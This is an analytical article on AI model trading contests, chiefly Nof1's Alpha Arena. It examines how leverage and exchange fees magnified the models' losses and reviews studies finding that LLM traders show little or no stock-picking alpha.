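- Claude and Qwen usually held one or two positions at a time, while some other models held most or all of the six coins.
- In trials before the launch, Gemini was more likely than the others to abandon its exit plan and close early.

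Sina cautions that the contest cannot separate a model's own tendencies from the effect of the risk rules in the prompt. That is true of how common a habit is, since a different prompt might, for example, have made every model go short more often. But all the models in Season 1 received the same prompt, and Claude rarely went short while Gemini often did, so at least part of that difference must come from the models.

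Qwen made 43 trades in 17 days in Season 1, or about 2.5 a day, and about 40 times as many per day in its Situational Awareness run. An investor relying on its Season 1 record would have expected far fewer trades. The version of Qwen was the same, but the market, the harness and the instructions were different, and Nof1 may have counted trades differently or called the model more often. Qwen finished first in Season 1, but its ranking then fell, with an average loss of about 40 percent. OpenAI's entry rose from last in Season 1 to second among the five models with a published average, though GPT-5.1 had replaced GPT-5.

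Because of these differences, a firm that replaced Claude with Gemini and changed nothing else could see its portfolio go from mostly long to partly short without anyone having decided on it. Doug Clinton, who runs the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, told Bloomberg that the models have "personalities that you have to manage almost like a human analyst". He said that telling a model about a bias it is showing can improve its results. Qwen's case suggests that the firm would also have to check whether a model's known habits persist each time the prompt or market changes.

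### What one run per mode can prove

Sina calls the four modes a controlled experiment. They did control for market conditions, since the same models traded the same contracts at the same time. But each model had only one account per mode. Models do not always answer the same prompt the same way, and one different trade early on changes the account data the model receives at every later decision. Nof1 had already found that rankings varied from run to run in Season 1. Without a second account under the same instructions, nobody can tell how much the results of two runs of the same model would have differed by chance.

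GPT-5.1 lost 12.5 percent under instructions to be careful and gained 8.9 percent when it had to use high leverage. Luck is a more plausible explanation for the difference than high leverage making GPT-5.1 a safer trader, and it could also explain Grok's 34.6 percent in Situational Awareness. The models in Situational Awareness could also react to each other, so one lucky trade by Grok could have changed how the seven other accounts traded. The eight results are therefore not separate tests of the instructions.

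The results for all the models together give stronger evidence about Monk Mode. In the later figures, all seven models with published results did better in Monk Mode than in New Baseline. The average loss was 7 percent in Monk Mode and 41 percent in New Baseline. If the instructions made no difference and the seven comparisons were independent, the chance of all seven models doing better in the same mode would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 64.

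The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The models traded the same few stocks, so a single market move could have affected many accounts in the same way. Six of the seven New Baseline figures come only from the school project, and Grok 4 is missing. The comparison again depends on the date. On December 3, Grok 4.20's Monk Mode account was about $1,270 behind its New Baseline account and moved ahead only after the official close.

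Even so, Monk Mode probably did reduce losses, plausibly because it made the models trade less. Fees, which rise with the amount traded, were lower in six of the seven Monk Mode accounts, so most models seem to have followed the instruction to trade less. When the typical account is losing 41 percent, trading less should bring a model's result closer to zero, even if its decisions are no better. In a fortnight when the models' trades were making money, the same instruction might have reduced their profits.

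DeepSeek does not fit this explanation. It gained 7 percent in Monk Mode and lost 51 percent in New Baseline, even though it paid more in fees in Monk Mode and used the same average leverage in both. Either the instructions led it to choose better trades or it was lucky, and two accounts are too few to tell which.

Nof1 could settle such questions by simultaneously running several accounts for each combination of model and mode. If five DeepSeek accounts in Monk Mode all finished well ahead of five in New Baseline, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Running five accounts for each of the 32 combinations would require $1.6 million at $10,000 per account. Using $2,000 accounts would reduce the total to $320,000, and their smaller orders would also move the thin market less.

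## How leverage and fees enlarged the losses

Leverage magnified the models' gains and losses in Season 1.5, along with the fees they paid. When an account holds positions worth ten times its value, a price move of just over 3 percent against them wipes out a third of its money. An account that traded large technology stocks at random for two weeks without leverage would be unlikely to lose that much.

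### How a small move becomes a large loss

Just before its bitcoin trade closed in Season 1, for example, Claude's account was worth $12,296 and held long positions of $68,732 in bitcoin, $12,654 in XRP and $9,834 in ether, according to Nof1's snapshot. That is a leverage of 7.4, so a 1 percent fall in all three coins would have cost 7.4 percent of the account. A 13.5 percent fall would have wiped it out, and the exchange would have started closing positions before then. Holding three coins gave little protection because large cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together.

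Claude's stop-losses limited the damage only slightly. If all three coins had fallen to their stops, the account would have lost about $4,570, or 37 percent. Bitcoin and ether had to fall only about 4 percent to reach their stops, and XRP about 11 percent. The amounts Claude listed as at risk total just $1,949, because it had measured them from the purchase prices and never updated them as its gains grew.

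Leverage also rises as an account loses money. If all three coins had fallen 3 percent, which would not have triggered any of the stops, Claude would have held $88,483 of positions in an account worth $9,559, a leverage of 9.3. To keep its leverage at 7.4, it would have had to sell as prices fell, and in the Season 1 harness it could only do that by closing a whole position.

Leverage in the stock round was probably similar, though the evidence is less exact. Lu and Wang give averages of 8 to 9 for the New Baseline accounts, which could describe either the total value of positions relative to the account or the leverage setting on each position. These can differ widely. Among the agents that Barton and colleagues studied on Hyperliquid, the median setting was 5, but positions were typically worth only about a tenth of the account. The Alpha Arena models did take large positions relative to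 their accounts. On December 12, DeepSeek closed a $28,040 position in the Nasdaq index contract, and its account ended with $4,947, so that position alone put its leverage at about 5.7. Grok 4.20 closed a Microsoft position worth about four times its account the same morning.

Accounts like these can lose money quickly in a calm market. DeepSeek's New Baseline account lost a quarter of its value between December 3 and December 10, while the S&P 500 ended the week 0.2 percent lower.

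### Why price swings alone shrink an account

If a stock rises 1.5 percent one day and falls 1.5 percent the next, an investor without leverage ends up 0.0225 percent down. At a leverage of 10, a $10,000 account grows to $11,500, then loses 15 percent of that larger amount and ends at $9,775. This loss of 2.25 percent is a hundred times as large, although the leverage is ten times as high.

The general rule appears in Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, which shows that an investment's typical growth rate is its mean return minus half its variance. Leverage multiplies the mean return by L and the variance by L squared, which gives:

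growth ≈ Lm − L²s²/2

Here m is the mean daily return on the positions and s is their volatility, the typical size of a daily move. For a model with no forecasting ability, m is zero and only the second term remains. With s at 1.5 percent and L at 10, the typical account loses about 1.1 percent a day, or about 10 percent over the nine trading days of the official season. With s at 3 percent, which is not unusual for a stock like Tesla, it loses 4.5 percent a day, or a third of its value over the season. The formula assumes constant leverage, which the models did not maintain, so these figures are only a guide.

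That last figure matches the contest's overall loss but does not explain it, because the formula describes the median account, not the average. If m is zero, the average over a very large number of accounts stays at $10,000, since a few large gains offset many moderate losses. Peters gives an example with an average return of 5 percent per period and volatility of 45 percent. The average wealth of many imaginary investors grows by 5 percent per period, but over the long run each investor's money shrinks by about 5 percent per period.

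Nof1 spread its $320,000 over 32 accounts. Price swings can explain why most of the accounts lost money, but the total should have fallen much less, since gains in some accounts would partly offset losses in others. The total fell by a third because of costs, wrong forecasts, or bad luck that hit many accounts at once since they held the same few stocks.

Swings do not fully explain the number of losing accounts either. If every account had traded at a constant leverage of 10, with no skill and no costs, about 13 of the 32 would have finished in profit at a volatility of 1.5 percent, and about 10 at 3 percent. Only 6 did. The shortfall is weak evidence because the accounts were not independent, but it also suggests that something besides swings contributed to the losses.

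### How much leverage an edge can justify

In the formula, the benefit of leverage grows in proportion to L and the harm in proportion to its square. Growth is therefore highest when L = m/s², which is known as the Kelly rule. *Leverage efficiency* (2011) traces the optimal leverage to work by John Kelly in 1956 and credits this form to Robert Merton in 1969. At twice the Kelly leverage, typical growth falls to zero, and beyond that the account shrinks even if the trader's forecasts are good on average.

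Peters gives the example of a market that returns 5 percent more than a riskless asset and has a volatility of 18 percent. The best leverage is 0.05/0.18², or about 1.54. If those are annual figures, the typical account at a leverage of 9 would lose more than half its money in a year, even with a correct bet that the market would rise.

At a volatility of 1.5 percent a day, a leverage of 10 would be optimal only if a model's positions gained an average of 0.225 percent a day before costs, or about 57 percent a year without compounding. The model would need half that gain just to keep the typical account from shrinking. Few investors have sustained such an edge. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found no statistically significant alpha in any of 91 test runs by six models. The Kelly leverage for a model without an edge is zero, so the models in Alpha Arena were almost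 certainly betting far too much.

Betting big can make sense in a contest. Peters recounts Kelly's example of a gambler whose wife gives him a dollar to bet each week. He should maximise his expected return, because he gets a new dollar next week however badly he does. Alpha Arena's models were in a similar position, because Nof1 told them to maximise profit and gave them a fresh $10,000 for each account. High leverage is reasonable for a contestant that has an edge and isn't risking its own savings, but without an edge it increases the fees and adds nothing to the expected profit.

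Nof1 showed the models their Sharpe ratio to discourage risky behaviour, but this could not have discouraged leverage itself. Doubling every position doubles both the return and its variability, so the ratio stays the same, as Peters points out. Apart from the effect of costs and liquidations, a model's Sharpe ratio would have been the same with a leverage of 2 as with one of 20.

The Kelly rule also calls for much smaller positions in volatile assets, but there is evidence that LLM agents don't make this adjustment. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by market volatility over the previous 24 hours. Volatility in the top group was 5.7 times that in the bottom one, so for the same expected return, the rule would cut leverage by a factor of about 32. Median leverage was instead 5 in all six groups, and positions were somewhat larger in the more volatile markets.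 The median return fell from −0.11 percent in the calmest group to −0.98 percent in the most volatile. Liquidations ended only 3.2 percent of the positions but accounted for 74 percent of the gross loss.

The same company had its agents calculate and state how far the price was from liquidation before they traded, to make them more careful. The agents did this in 45 percent of the turns in which they opened a position, and chose the same sizes as before. Those that stated the distance were liquidated more often, in 5.8 percent of cases against 1.2 percent, probably because more aggressive agents were the ones stating it. These results suggest that telling a model about a risk isn't enough to make it take a smaller position. They don't carry over directly to Alpha Arena, because most of the accounts held imaginary money and users' settings largely determined the leverage, whereas Nof1's models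 generally chose their own.

### What the exchange charged

Hyperliquid charges fees on the full value of a position, not just the trader's own money in it, so the fees as a share of the account rise in proportion to leverage. Hyperliquid's *Fees* lists a basic rate of 0.045 percent for takers, who accept offers already on the exchange, and 0.015 percent for makers, who post offers and wait for someone to accept them. A taker who uses the whole account at 10 times leverage pays 0.45 percent of it to open a position and the same again to close it. Fifty of these round trips would consume about 36 percent of the account, even if prices never moved.

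Those rates apply to Hyperliquid's own contracts, such as the bitcoin contract in Season 1. The stock contracts came from trade.xyz, an outside operator, and Hyperliquid lets such operators add their own charge. According to *trade xyz* by DefiLlama, which last checked the rates in May 2026, the added charge roughly doubles the standard fee, to between 0.07 and 0.09 percent for takers.

The rates probably changed during the contest. On November 19, the day Nof1 announced the season, Hyperliquid announced a discount called growth mode, which cuts fees on new markets by at least 90 percent. The Defiant's *Hyperliquid to Roll Out ‘Growth Mode’ to Supercharge New Markets* gave the reduced taker rate as 0.0045 to 0.009 percent. The Defiant's *TradeXYZ Crosses $500 Million in Daily Volume* reported that the discount took effect the following weekend, two or three days into the official season.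 An operator has to switch growth mode on for each contract, and it is unclear which of the contest's contracts had it, or from what date.

The difference is large, as the following figures for a taker with a leverage of 10 show.

| Rate per side | Where it applies | Cost of one round trip | Cost of 50 round trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | trade.xyz contracts, upper standard rate | 1.8% | 60% |
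| 0.045% | Hyperliquid's own contracts | 0.9% | 36% |
| 0.009% | Growth mode, upper rate | 0.18% | 9% |
| 0.0045% | Growth mode, lower rate | 0.09% | 4% |

One of Grok 4.20's trades shows how fees at the standard rate reduce the gains from quick trades. On Friday, November 21, before the discount began, Grok apparently bought 28.6 Nvidia contracts in its Monk Mode account at $180.12 and sold them nine minutes later at $180.88, for a gain of about $22. At 0.09 percent per side, fees would have taken about $9 of that. If the price had risen by 32 cents or less, the trade would have lost money.

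Research on LLM traders often leaves out trading costs. The survey *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that only two of the systems it covered explicitly modelled them. It estimates that round-trip costs of 0.1 to 0.2 percent can reduce the annual return of a system that trades daily by 25 to 50 percentage points, even without leverage.

### Nof1's cure for overtrading

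Nof1 ran into the problem before Season 1 began. In its early trial runs, trading costs dominated the results, because the models traded too often and took small, quick profits that the fees wiped out. It changed the prompt in four ways:

- It required an explicit exit plan for each trade.
- It encouraged fewer, larger positions in which the model had more conviction.
- It introduced leverage.
- It tied the size of a position to the model's stated confidence.

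The exit plans and the advice to trade less address the cause of the losses from fees. A trade closed at a 3 percent gain incurs the same fee as one closed at a 0.1 percent gain. Claude's bitcoin trade gained about $1,840, and fees at the taker rate would have been about $61, or 3 percent of the gain.

Larger positions and leverage don't by themselves increase a trade's gain relative to its fees, because both grow in proportion to the position. At 0.045 percent per side, a 0.1 percent gain on a $10,000 position earns $10 and costs $9 in fees, while the same gain on a $100,000 position earns $100 and costs $90. Leverage may have helped indirectly, if models traded less often when a single trade could make a meaningful sum. Nof1 doesn't explain its reasoning on this point or report how much each change reduced the costs.

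Making fewer but larger trades to reduce fees very likely increased the loss from volatility. Suppose a model goes from 50 round trips at a leverage of 2 to 10 round trips at a leverage of 10. It trades the same total amount, so it pays the same fees, about 9 percent of the account at Hyperliquid's basic rate. But its volatility loss is 25 times as large for every hour it holds a position. If each trade lasts as long as before, the model is in the market for a fifth of the time, and its total volatility loss is still five times as large. Exit plans with distant targets would make the trades last longer and increase the loss further. Tying position size to confidence made matters worse, since Nof1 itself found that confidence was unrelated to performance. The Kelly rule allows a larger position when the edge is larger, but an overconfident model takes the larger position without the larger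 edge.

A model that trades rarely can still pay high fees. Protos reports that in Season 1 Qwen paid the most of any model, $1,654 on 43 trades, while Gemini paid $1,331 on 238. That is about $38 per trade for Qwen and less than $6 for Gemini, so if both paid similar rates, Qwen's average position must have been roughly seven times as large. Qwen made about $3,890 before fees and paid 43 percent of it in fees. Gemini would have lost about $4,340 even without fees.

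The stock round kept at least some of the earlier safeguards. 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026), a company blog post, says that the models could use up to 20x leverage but still had to set stops, targets and invalidation rules. Sina nevertheless judges that the costs of overtrading were more evident than in Season 1, and the available fee totals mostly support this.

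### Fees in the stock round

Lu and Wang recorded the fees of seven models in two of the four modes. In the table below, the result before fees is the final profit or loss with the fees added back.

| Model | New Baseline result | Fees | Before fees | Monk Mode result | Fees | Before fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | $966 | +$1,014 | +$366 | $298 | +$664 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | $907 | −$1,053 | −$1,252 | $529 | −$723 |
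| Kimi K2 Thinking | −$5,765 | $2,114 | −$3,652 | −$1,045 | $1,830 | +$786 |
| Qwen3-Max | −$4,137 | $1,299 | −$2,838 | −$679 | $582 | −$97 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −$5,053 | $1,305 | −$3,748 | +$730 | $1,923 | +$2,652 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | $1,876 | −$4,618 | −$1,094 | $1,067 | −$27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | $2,086 | −$3,339 | −$1,915 | $364 | −$1,552 |
| All seven | −$28,786 | $10,553 | −$18,234 | −$4,888 | $6,592 | +$1,704 |

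In New Baseline, fees made up 37 percent of the combined loss. In Monk Mode, the seven accounts together would have made a small profit without fees. Fees turned Kimi's $786 profit there into a $1,045 loss and made up almost all of Gemini's loss. Grok 4.20 lost 95 percent of its New Baseline profit to fees.

Nobody else has published fee totals for the round. The figures probably include the test phase and the trading after the official close, so they cover more days than Season 1 did. Three of the seven New Baseline accounts paid more in fees than Qwen's $1,654, the highest total in Season 1, but they may have traded for almost twice as long.

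DeepSeek's fees are also uncertain. Lu and Wang list $1,305 for New Baseline but elsewhere give about $2,000, so the totals for its two accounts may be swapped. If so, DeepSeek paid less in Monk Mode, as the other six models did. Correcting the totals would raise the fee share in New Baseline to 39 percent and leave Monk Mode with a profit of about $1,090 before fees.

Kimi's $2,114 in New Baseline fees would mean about $2.3 million of trades at a rate of 0.09 percent, or about $23 million at 0.009 percent. Its account started with $10,000, so even the lower figure is 235 times the starting money. By comparison, *OpenPM* (2026) tested models that rebalanced a stock portfolio on 44 days without leverage, and they traded a total of 22 to 44 times the portfolio's value. The most active ones lost 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points to costs, enough to put them behind an S&P 500 fund. The average New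 Baseline account in Alpha Arena lost about 15 percent of its starting money to fees.

Low turnover was not enough to beat the index fund in that test either. GPT-5 traded the least of the models that rebalanced daily and returned 4.2 percent, against 5.8 percent for the fund.

### How far the loss can be divided

Fees are the only part of the loss that anyone has measured, and only for 14 of the 32 accounts. Those 14 lost $33,675 in total and paid $17,145 in fees, about half of the loss. If the other 18 paid similar amounts, fees for the whole contest came to roughly $40,000, or around 40 percent of the total loss. The true share could be higher, because eight of those 18 were in Max Leverage. Lu and Wang excluded that mode from their analysis, saying its high transaction fees distorted the account values.

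As a rough check, the Hyperliquid agents that Barton and colleagues studied lost a combined $217,000 with fees at a standard rate and $148,000 without fees, so fees accounted for about a third of the loss. Barton and colleagues concluded that fees did not explain the losses. Fees do not explain the losses in New Baseline either, where six of the seven accounts would have lost money without them.

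Leverage can't be assigned a separate share of the loss as fees can, because it multiplied both the fees and the trading losses. Average leverage in the seven New Baseline accounts was about 8.8, if Lu and Wang's figures describe whole accounts. Without leverage, the same trades would have lost about 5 percent of the models' combined money instead of 41 percent, or about 8 percent if average leverage was really closer to 5. By this measure, leverage accounted for most of the money lost and fees for more than a third, with some of the loss counted in both shares.

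Excluding fees, the New Baseline positions lost about 3 percent, and leverage multiplied that loss. The 3 percent includes funding payments and the cost of filling large orders in a thin market, neither of which Lu and Wang report separately. Wrong forecasts may have contributed, but bad luck could easily produce a loss of that size over a few weeks. The Monk Mode positions had no such loss for leverage to multiply. Because the trades are on a public blockchain, someone could still work out the fees and funding payments for all 32 accounts, but that would not show whether the remaining losses came from bad forecasts or bad luck.

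## Whether the models could predict prices

Without leverage and fees, the New Baseline positions would have lost about 3 percent and the Monk Mode positions would have roughly broken even. Either result could be luck, so neither shows how well the models forecast.

For Season 1, the blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) compared the models with a program that traded the same six coins at random, with similar leverage and about as often. In late October, when Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money, random trading matched the best model in about 10 percent of simulations. At that rate, at least one of six independent random traders would do that well nearly half the time. By the end of the season, none of the six models stood out from the random results.

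High leverage makes results swing so widely that they would hide a small ability to forecast prices. Tests without leverage give better evidence, especially when researchers separate the effect of a model's trading decisions from that of overall market movements.

### Alpha and factor exposure

An investor can get much of a typical stock portfolio's return cheaply from index funds. Most of it usually comes from the market as a whole. A portfolio's beta is the percentage it tends to move when the market moves 1 percent, so a portfolio split evenly between an index fund and cash has a beta of 0.5. Other parts come from styles, such as growth (companies that investors expect to expand quickly) or momentum (stocks that have recently done well). Together, the market and the styles make up the portfolio's factor exposure, and alpha is what remains:

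portfolio return − cash return = alpha + beta × (market return − cash return) + return from styles + luck

If the market returns 10 percent in a year and cash returns 4 percent, a portfolio with a beta of 0.5 should earn 4 + 0.5 × 6, or 7 percent. If it earns 8 percent, it seems to have an alpha of 1 percent. But if the portfolio also had an exposure of 0.2 to growth stocks, and growth stocks beat the market by 5 points that year, that exposure added 0.2 × 5, or 1 point, and the alpha is zero.

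Leverage makes it easier to mistake market exposure for skill. A $10,000 account that bought $90,000 of the Nasdaq contract on the morning of November 21 and held it until the morning of December 12 would have gained about $3,650, or 36 percent, before fees and funding. That is slightly more than the 34.6 percent Grok 4.20 earned in the contest's best run, and it would have required no judgment about individual companies. Grok's return alone does not show whether it chose its trades well or was mostly long in a rising market.

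### No alpha in 91 runs

Wang designed a benchmark, rta-bench-1, to make this distinction. The study, from November 2026, replays three periods of the US stock market: the rise from January to November 2026, the fall of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. A model starts each period with $100,000 of imaginary money and can hold up to ten of 56 large US stocks. It cannot borrow or sell short.

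The model decides once every five trading days, after the close. Its prompt describes the market and the model's account, and lists each stock's recent returns, technical indicators and up to three headlines. The software shows a headline only after its publication time. In 48 of the 91 runs, it also hides company names and dates to make it harder for a model to recognise the period. The model's orders fill at the next morning's opening price, with trading costs.

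Wang tested six small and mid-size models, not the strongest available: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.2 3B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a later version of the Claude model that traded in Alpha Arena. The table shows the results of the runs with hidden names.

| | 2026 rise | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
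| Average returns of the six models, lowest to highest | −0.6% to +8.1% | −8.4% to +1.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Average share of the models' money in stocks | 57% | 44% | 49% |

In 2022 all six models beat the fund by keeping more than half of their money in cash, which is not necessarily evidence of skill. In 2020 they moved in and out of stocks at the wrong times. They had 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14 percent at its low in March, and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the rebound. Only Sonnet 4.6 beat the fund that year, by leaning toward growth stocks.

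Wang then measured each run's exposure to the market, company size, growth and momentum. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78 percent of the return, with gains and losses both counted by absolute size. None of the 91 alphas, the returns left after accounting for these exposures, was statistically significant. This is weak evidence about any single run, because an alpha would have to reach about 14 percent a year to be distinguishable from chance. The average alpha across all runs was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1. This is stronger evidence, and it makes a large positive alpha very unlikely for these models in this setting.

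Half of the models' 9,101 purchases and sales came out ahead of the S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days. The stocks the models sold later beat the fund by an average of 0.32 percent, so the models tended to sell too early.

Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. A run without skill should rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the models ranked at about the 54th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile, but six ranked below the 5th. In a similar test on whole portfolios, the models ranked at the 48th percentile against stocks from the same sectors and the 55th against stocks from any sector. The models may have gained a little from their choice of sectors, but not from their choice of stocks within them.

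Alpha Arena also allowed short selling, which Wang tested in 54 further runs with three models and a list of nine stocks and index funds. The stocks the models shorted in 2022 trailed the S&P 500 fund by 1.1 percent over the next five days, but those they shorted in 2020 beat it by 2.2 percent, because the models went short after the crash. Alpha stayed negative in all but one setting.

### Good headlines did not help

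News was one of the main additions to Alpha Arena's stock round, and Wang's study gives the clearest evidence of how useful it might have been. The five models that traded regularly were all more likely to buy a stock when its headlines were positive. (The sixth, Llama, usually bought one stock and kept it.) But the tone of the headlines was almost unrelated to the stock's return over the next five days, relative to the S&P 500 fund. The rank correlation was 0.004, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

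Wang then reran two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, without headlines. Their returns fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −3.4 to +2.7. In another set of runs, Wang paired each stock's code name with another company's headlines. Returns fell by 2.2 points, again within the margin of error. The models had used the news, citing it as the reason for 29 percent of their decisions in the ordinary runs, but it did not measurably improve those decisions.

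Bad news made almost no difference to what the models sold, either. They sold 31.4 percent of the holdings that had recently had a bad headline. When Wang hid the headlines, they still sold 31.2 percent of such holdings, presumably because the prices had already fallen.

These results apply only partly to Alpha Arena, whose models traded more often and could react sooner, but they make it less surprising that adding news to the harness didn't stop the losses.

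### An 85 percent return without stock selection

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models, and some earned much better returns. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the AI company Stepfun, had ten models trade the stocks in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland Chinese companies. The test ran from January 2024 to April 10, 2026. The models made decisions every trading day and could buy stocks but not short them. They saw only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from these, and codes replaced the names and dates.

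Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85 percent while the index returned 37 percent, and four other models also beat the index. Zhu and colleagues split each model's daily returns into three parts. The common part is what stocks in the index generally earned, the style part comes from favoring certain types of stock, and selection is the remainder, which they treat as alpha.

| Model | Total return | Common | Style | Selection | Yearly trading as a multiple of the portfolio |
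|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | 14 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | 32 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 | 44 |
| CSI 300 index | +36.9% | – | – | – | – |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 | 101 |
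| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | 85 |

Stock selection contributed nothing to Qwen's 85 percent return. The three parts of that return add up to only 70.3 percent because they are sums of daily returns and leave out compounding. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the total return and the sum of its parts is too large for compounding to explain. The total returns are medians over several runs and the parts are averages, so at least one of GPT-5.5's runs probably did much worse than the median.

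Joachim Klement, who writes an investment newsletter, titled his article on the study *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026). He points out that the best selection result was Claude's "tiny 0.2%" and that every other model's was negative, in some cases catastrophically. He says the test lasted 16 months, but it lasted about 27, which makes Claude's figure even smaller per year.

His reading of the figures is right, but the title overstates what they show. The models had no news, company accounts or web search, so the study tests whether they can pick stocks from price data alone. Choosing the right investment style at the right time may also be a kind of skill. But the same style can lose money in the next market, and one period is not enough to tell a good choice from a lucky one.

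The four models with the worst selection also traded the most, but trading costs are too small to explain their results. At the study's rates, trading 100 times the portfolio's value in a year costs about 10 percent of the portfolio, or about 22 percent over the whole test, while GLM-5.1's selection figure was −61.9. These models seem to have made bad choices often, in addition to paying for too many trades.

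### A study that did find an edge

Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, reported a more favourable result. Every trading day from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked a leading US model to rate each stock in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies, on a scale from −5 to +5. The model searched the web itself, and they collected its scores before the market opened, so it could not have known the outcome.

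A portfolio of the 20 highest-rated stocks, updated daily, gained about 50 percent, while the index gained 26 percent. After adjusting for the market, momentum and four other factors, Chen and Pu found an alpha of 0.184 percent a day. If they had tested only this portfolio, chance alone would produce an alpha that far from zero about once in 70 times. The lowest-rated stocks did no worse than the market. Across all the stocks, the correlation between score and next-day return was 0.00.

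Chen and Pu suggest that good news is easy to recognise online, while companies obscure bad news and social media adds noise to it. That may be right, but luck could also produce an edge confined to the top 20 stocks out of 1,000. They tried larger portfolios and several time horizons, which made a lucky result more likely. Their six factors also don't include one for AI or technology stocks, so if the portfolio leaned toward those stocks in a year when they did well, the extra return could appear as alpha.

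The result is still the best evidence here that a model might be able to pick stocks, and the test period included all of Season 1.5. Even a real edge would have been hard to use in Alpha Arena, where the models could choose from about six companies and one index instead of 1,000 stocks. Fees could also have cancelled it out. At trade.xyz's upper standard rate, replacing the whole portfolio every day would cost 0.18 percent a day, almost exactly the alpha that Chen and Pu found.

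### Do models know how much each signal matters?

Azhang says LLMs lacked an edge because they are bad at weighing the many influences on a stock. Zhu and colleagues' study provides a test, because they also ran 18 conventional statistical models on the same market. These had learned from earlier years of data how nine price-based measures related to later returns. Fourteen of the 18 beat the index, compared with five of the ten LLMs.

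The statistical models and the LLMs both favoured stocks that had done well over the past year, stood near their 52-week highs and were easy to trade. But the statistical models preferred less volatile stocks, while the LLMs tended to pick volatile ones that had recently moved a lot. One LLM, for example, bought a stock because it had the largest gains of any over the last day and the last five days, which it called "explosive short-term strength".

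This supports Azhang's explanation, but Zhu and colleagues did not split the statistical models' returns into exposure and selection, so those models may have chosen better styles without picking better stocks.

In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026), the investment firm Elm Wealth tested whether AI models that knew the news could also predict its effect on prices. Four models saw 15 front pages of the Wall Street Journal, with any mention of market moves blacked out. For each page, they bet on US stocks and government bonds as if they had received the paper a day early.

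Even when given the next day's news, the standard versions of the models got the direction of prices right only 42 to 61 percent of the time. More capable versions of three of them reached 55 to 68 percent. The front pages dated from 2008 to 2022, so the models may have remembered some of the days, although Elm Wealth told them to use only general knowledge and reasoning. Five successful professional traders guessed direction about as well as Claude and ChatGPT. It is evidently hard for anyone to judge how a market will react to news, though the results suggest that stronger models do it better.

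The same experiment shows that bet size can hide a small forecasting ability. Grok's bets were profitable on average, but its stock positions averaged about 12 times its wealth, and it ended with slightly less money than it started with. Elm Wealth calculated that with bets 60 percent smaller, Grok would have turned $1 million into $1.27 million.

Models may also be able to learn how much signals matter. Ralph Koijen and Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago tested three leading models on nearly 2,000 earnings announcements in late 2025. According to UChicago News' *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves*, the best models explained about 17 percent of the same-day price moves, partly because they learned as they went and recorded their insights in digital notebooks. However, the test was of explaining a move as it happens, while a trader would need to act before the price adjusts.

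### Are the useful methods secret?

Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue Management, argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that public trading bots are badly underspecified compared with the systems of firms that trade successfully over minutes to days. Those firms, he writes, have built separate processes for finding signals, constructing portfolios and controlling trading costs. They never publish many of the practical techniques, so a model cannot learn them from its training data or find them online.

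The models failed to match public methods, so a lack of knowledge does not fully explain their poor results. A textbook trend-following rule made more money than every model in two of Wang's three periods. The statistical models in the Chinese study were also public, with published default settings. Interactive Brokers' *LLMs and the Shortening Shelf Life of Copyable Alpha* describes public data and code from Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann that reproduce nearly all published predictors of stock returns. The models had plenty of public material to draw on but used it poorly, at least with the prompts they received.

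The secrecy of successful funds' methods may still explain why the models lack alpha in the strict sense. Public methods can produce a good return through exposure to risk, but a signal that everyone can copy tends to stop working. The direct test would compare a model's results with and without a successful fund's private methods, but no fund has an obvious reason to publish such a comparison.

Izydorczyk also argues that successful AI traders would keep quiet, because trading pays better than online attention. Public contests would then show mostly failures even if some private systems worked. This is plausible, but there would be the same silence if nobody had succeeded.

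### Is the information already in the price?

The third explanation is competition among investors, which could limit profits even if the models had no weaknesses. If many skilled investors read the same news, their trades move the price until little profit is left for anyone else. Elm Wealth argues that in stock picking generally, one investor's alpha comes at another's expense, so an edge that is freely available soon disappears.

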